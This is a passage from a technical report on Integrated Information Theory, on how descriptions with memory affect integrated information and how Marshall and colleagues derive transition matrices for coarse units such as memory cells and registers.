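| 1,024 | 1/64 | 0.06 ibits |

With more than 16 intervals, the next state is harder to predict, which lowers the effect information. The noise therefore determines the best number of intervals for this wire. A general proof for physical systems would also have to cover φs, and systems with many interacting parts.

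### Leaking cells and missing gates

The main memory of most computers stores each bit as electric charge in a cell that leaks, so the chip has to rewrite every bit many times a second. Suppose a newly written cell has three units of charge, loses one at each update, and reads as "on" until the charge is gone. If all we know is that the cell is on now, we can't tell whether it will be on next. If we also know that it was on at the two previous updates, we know it will be off next. If we knew the current charge, we could predict both the next charge and the next reading without knowing any earlier states.

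Leaving out the logic between registers has a similar effect. Suppose register B copies a gate G, which copies register A, and each copy takes one update. In a model of only the registers, A's previous state determines B's next state, and A's present state doesn't help predict it. Adding G to the model removes this memory, because G's present state is A's previous state.

In both examples, made up for this report, the memory comes from a part of the hardware that the model leaves out. The remedy, as with gates sharing a power supply, is to find the missing part and include it. At the clock-cycle grain, adding G is unnecessary because the registers' tables already include its logic.

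### Adding the past instead of the missing part

One could also remove the memory by treating earlier states as extra units. The leaking cell would need two, one for each of its previous two readings. This works for predicting any system whose memory has a fixed length, but it doesn't suit IIT, because nobody can set an earlier reading now. Rewriting the cell changes only its charge and its future readings.

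The extra units can also create integrated information. Suppose a unit's next state always equals its state two updates ago, and a modeller adds its previous state as a second unit. Each unit then copies the other at every update, like the copying pair from the previous section, which has a φs of 2 ibits. That value is correct if the hardware stores the earlier state in a second register. Otherwise, the added unit copies the original only because of how "previous state" is defined, and that connection doesn't correspond to a physical wire that could be cut.

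Barrett and Mediano consider extending this to the whole past by giving every possible history equal weight and checking whether the probabilities converge as the histories get longer. They note that the probabilities don't converge for non-ergodic systems such as the random walk, where a single long run doesn't show everything the system could do. Equal weighting would also include histories that can't happen. In the walk above, for example, X can never go off after being on for exactly two updates.

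Kleiner and Tull, in *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory*, suggest using whole trajectories instead of a one-step matrix. They set part of a system to its present state, average over the possible states of the rest, and follow the probabilities through time. They mention several ways to get a single result from this, and prefer the limit as time goes to infinity. They say they don't consider their definitions satisfactory as a general version of IIT.

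Barrett and colleagues reply that the trajectory isn't determined either. Averaging over the present states of the rest of the system doesn't specify the past of those parts, and if the description has memory, their future depends on their past. This seems right, because Kleiner and Tull assume that a system's state determines its trajectory, which is true in fundamental physics but not for a description with memory.

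Taking the limit also reduces effect information to zero for any finite system whose noise eventually erases its past. In the noisy pair from the first section, for example, the probability of each of the four states approaches 0.25 whatever the starting state. If the pair has no noise and starts with only A on, it alternates between "only A on" and "only B on" forever, so there is no limit.

### How IIT builds a matrix for coarser units

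IIT's proponents seem not to have published a direct reply to the 2019 paper. Tononi and Koch (2016), in *A reply to Barrett (2016)*, responded to an earlier comment by Barrett. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic units*, first posted as a preprint in 2024, in effect answer the point about memory by explaining how to calculate a matrix for coarse units from the matrix for the finest ones.

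They assume a finest level of on-off units with a complete, memoryless transition probability matrix. A coarse unit is a group of fine units, observed over one or more fine updates, together with a rule that translates each sequence of fine states into "on" or "off". It can also have background units assigned to it, which may carry its influence to other coarse units. No fine unit can belong to two coarse units or be assigned to both.

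The procedure has four steps:

1. For each coarse unit, make a version of the fine matrix for updating that unit. The unit's own parts keep all their inputs, and the parts of every other coarse unit receive only noise. Background units keep inputs only from the coarse unit they are assigned to and from other background units assigned to it. Unassigned background units receive noise.
2. Multiply the fine probabilities from one update to the next to get the probability of each sequence of fine states.
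3. Average over the background's starting states, using its present state for effects and its inferred past state for causes. After that, the background can change during the coarse update.
4. Add up the probabilities of all the sequences that count as "on". For each present coarse state, average over all the fine sequences that could produce it, with equal weights. Then multiply the results for the separate units together.

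Noise in the first step prevents double counting. Without it, one coarse unit could influence another through the parts of a third, and those parts would count both as members of the third unit and as a connection between the other two.

Marshall and colleagues illustrate the procedure with two noisy AND-like units, A and B, which Mayner and colleagues later reanalyzed. When both are on, each stays on with probability 0.95. When both are off, each comes on with probability 0.05. When only one is on, it stays on with probability 0.05 and the other comes on with probability 0.06. A coarse unit made of A and B is on only when both are on, and it updates as often as they do.

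| Fine units now | Coarse unit now | Chance that the coarse unit is on next |
|---|---|---|
| Both on | On | 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 |
| Only A on | Off | 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.0030 |
| Only B on | Off | 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.0030 |
| Both off | Off | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 |

Three fine states count as "off", so the procedure averages the last three rows and gets about 0.0028. The coarse unit therefore almost always keeps its state. With both fine units off, the coarse unit's φs is 0.788 ibits by the 2023 formulas, compared with 0.005 for the pair of fine units.

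Marshall and colleagues allow every unit exactly two states, however coarse it is. They argue that a unit with more states would include the causal power of its fine parts in the coarse description, where no partition could cut it. Under this rule, the noisy wire with 16 intervals can't count as one unit with 4 ibits of effect information.

### Registers as coarse units

The parts of a coarse unit must also have a φs above zero as a system, and a higher φs than any other valid system that one could build from them at the same or a finer time step. Marshall and colleagues add this condition to rule out coarse units built from unrelated parts.

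The two registers that swap and hold on alternate steps fail this test under the formulas used here, because φs is zero for each register alone and for the two together. The two-step description with a φs of 2 ibits therefore cannot be used.

A register that keeps its value for many steps between swaps can pass the test, but the noise introduced in the first step of the procedure erases that value. Suppose A and B are single fine units and B copies A when the clock next rises, 20 fine updates from now. To update B, the procedure replaces all of A's inputs with noise, including the connection by which A keeps its own value. A loses its state after one update, so B copies noise.

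So even if one coarse update spans a whole clock cycle, one register's state influences another's at only a few moments in that cycle, when the signal leaves immediately and arrives just as the clock rises. This supports the conclusion that conventional computers have little integrated information, but the reason is a rule against double counting, not bottlenecks or stored programs. In this case the rule also removes an influence that A really has.

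### Whether this answers the objection about memory

Given a finite matrix without memory at the finest level, the procedure produces exactly one matrix for every valid coarse grain. It doesn't require the history that led to the present coarse state, because it gives equal weight to every fine sequence that could have led there. A coarse description with memory therefore no longer makes φs undefined. Barrett and colleagues cite the 2024 preprint when they explain grain, but they don't discuss this averaging rule in their argument about memory.

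The resulting matrix can predict the coarse unit's behavior poorly. For the leaking cell with three units of charge, weighting the three charges that read as "on" equally gives a 2/3 chance of staying on at each update. Applying that matrix three times gives a 30% chance that a newly written cell is still on after three updates, when it is certain to be off. IIT's proponents could reply that the matrix is meant to measure causal power over one update, not to predict later states.

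A more serious problem is that weighting fine states equally can put nearly all the weight on states the hardware rarely enters. In another hypothetical example, a memory cell has 60,000 places that can each hold one electron. The cell reads as "on" if more than half are full, and it loses 100 electrons at each update.

| What we assume about a cell that is on | Chance that it is still on after one update |
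|---|---|
| Newly written, with every place full | 1 |
| Every number of electrons above half is equally likely | 0.997 |
| Every arrangement with more than half the places full is equally likely | 0.41 |

If the places are the finest units, the procedure uses the last row. Far more arrangements fill about half of the places than nearly all of them, so a typical arrangement that reads as "on" is only about 100 electrons above the threshold. A working chip rewrites its cells long before their charge gets that low. The matrix therefore describes a memory cell that loses its bit more often than not, although the real cell is extremely reliable.

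Here the earlier problem of unused states affects the rows for states that the hardware does use. "On" is an ordinary state for a memory cell, but its row is misleading because it averages over fine-grained states that are almost all unusual.

The procedure also depends entirely on the finest level. Marshall and colleagues write that the fine matrix is the physical universe, not merely a description of it, and that there are no underlying properties such as mass or charge. If that is true, a complete fine matrix exists by definition, and any memory in a coarser description comes from details it leaves out.

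But that is a claim about fundamental physics, which a mathematical procedure can't establish. Barrett and colleagues point out that the most successful fundamental theories describe continuous fields in continuous time. They allow that space and time might be discrete at the extremely small scales where quantum gravity matters, but note that IIT doesn't justify its discrete units by appealing to physics at that level. If there is no finest level, the procedure has no matrix to start from.

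Marshall and colleagues treat the fine matrix as fixed for convenience, but expect it to change at every update. The second step of their procedure uses the same matrix for every fine update, so a coarse unit that spans several updates would need a rule for how the matrix changes between them. They leave this problem for future work.

### Quantum states and fields

Some proposed versions of IIT do without the transition probability matrix. In Zanardi, Tomka and Venuti's quantum version, as Kleiner and Tull describe it, a system's state is a density matrix, which gives the probabilities of the results of every possible measurement. A completely positive map replaces the transition probability matrix and turns each density matrix into the next. The "maximally mixed" state, in which no measurement result is favoured over another, replaces the equal weights. This version allows a continuous range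 of states, but it covers only finite-dimensional systems that evolve in steps. Barrett proposes a larger change, in which consciousness depends on the structure of a field at a single moment, most likely the electromagnetic field in the brain. Such a theory would avoid the problems in this section because it would need no transition probabilities, no prior over past states and no choice of grain. It would also give causes and effects a smaller role than they have in IIT. It does not yet have a formula to replace Φ, and Barrett and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether anyone can make IIT both well-defined and compatible with current physics.
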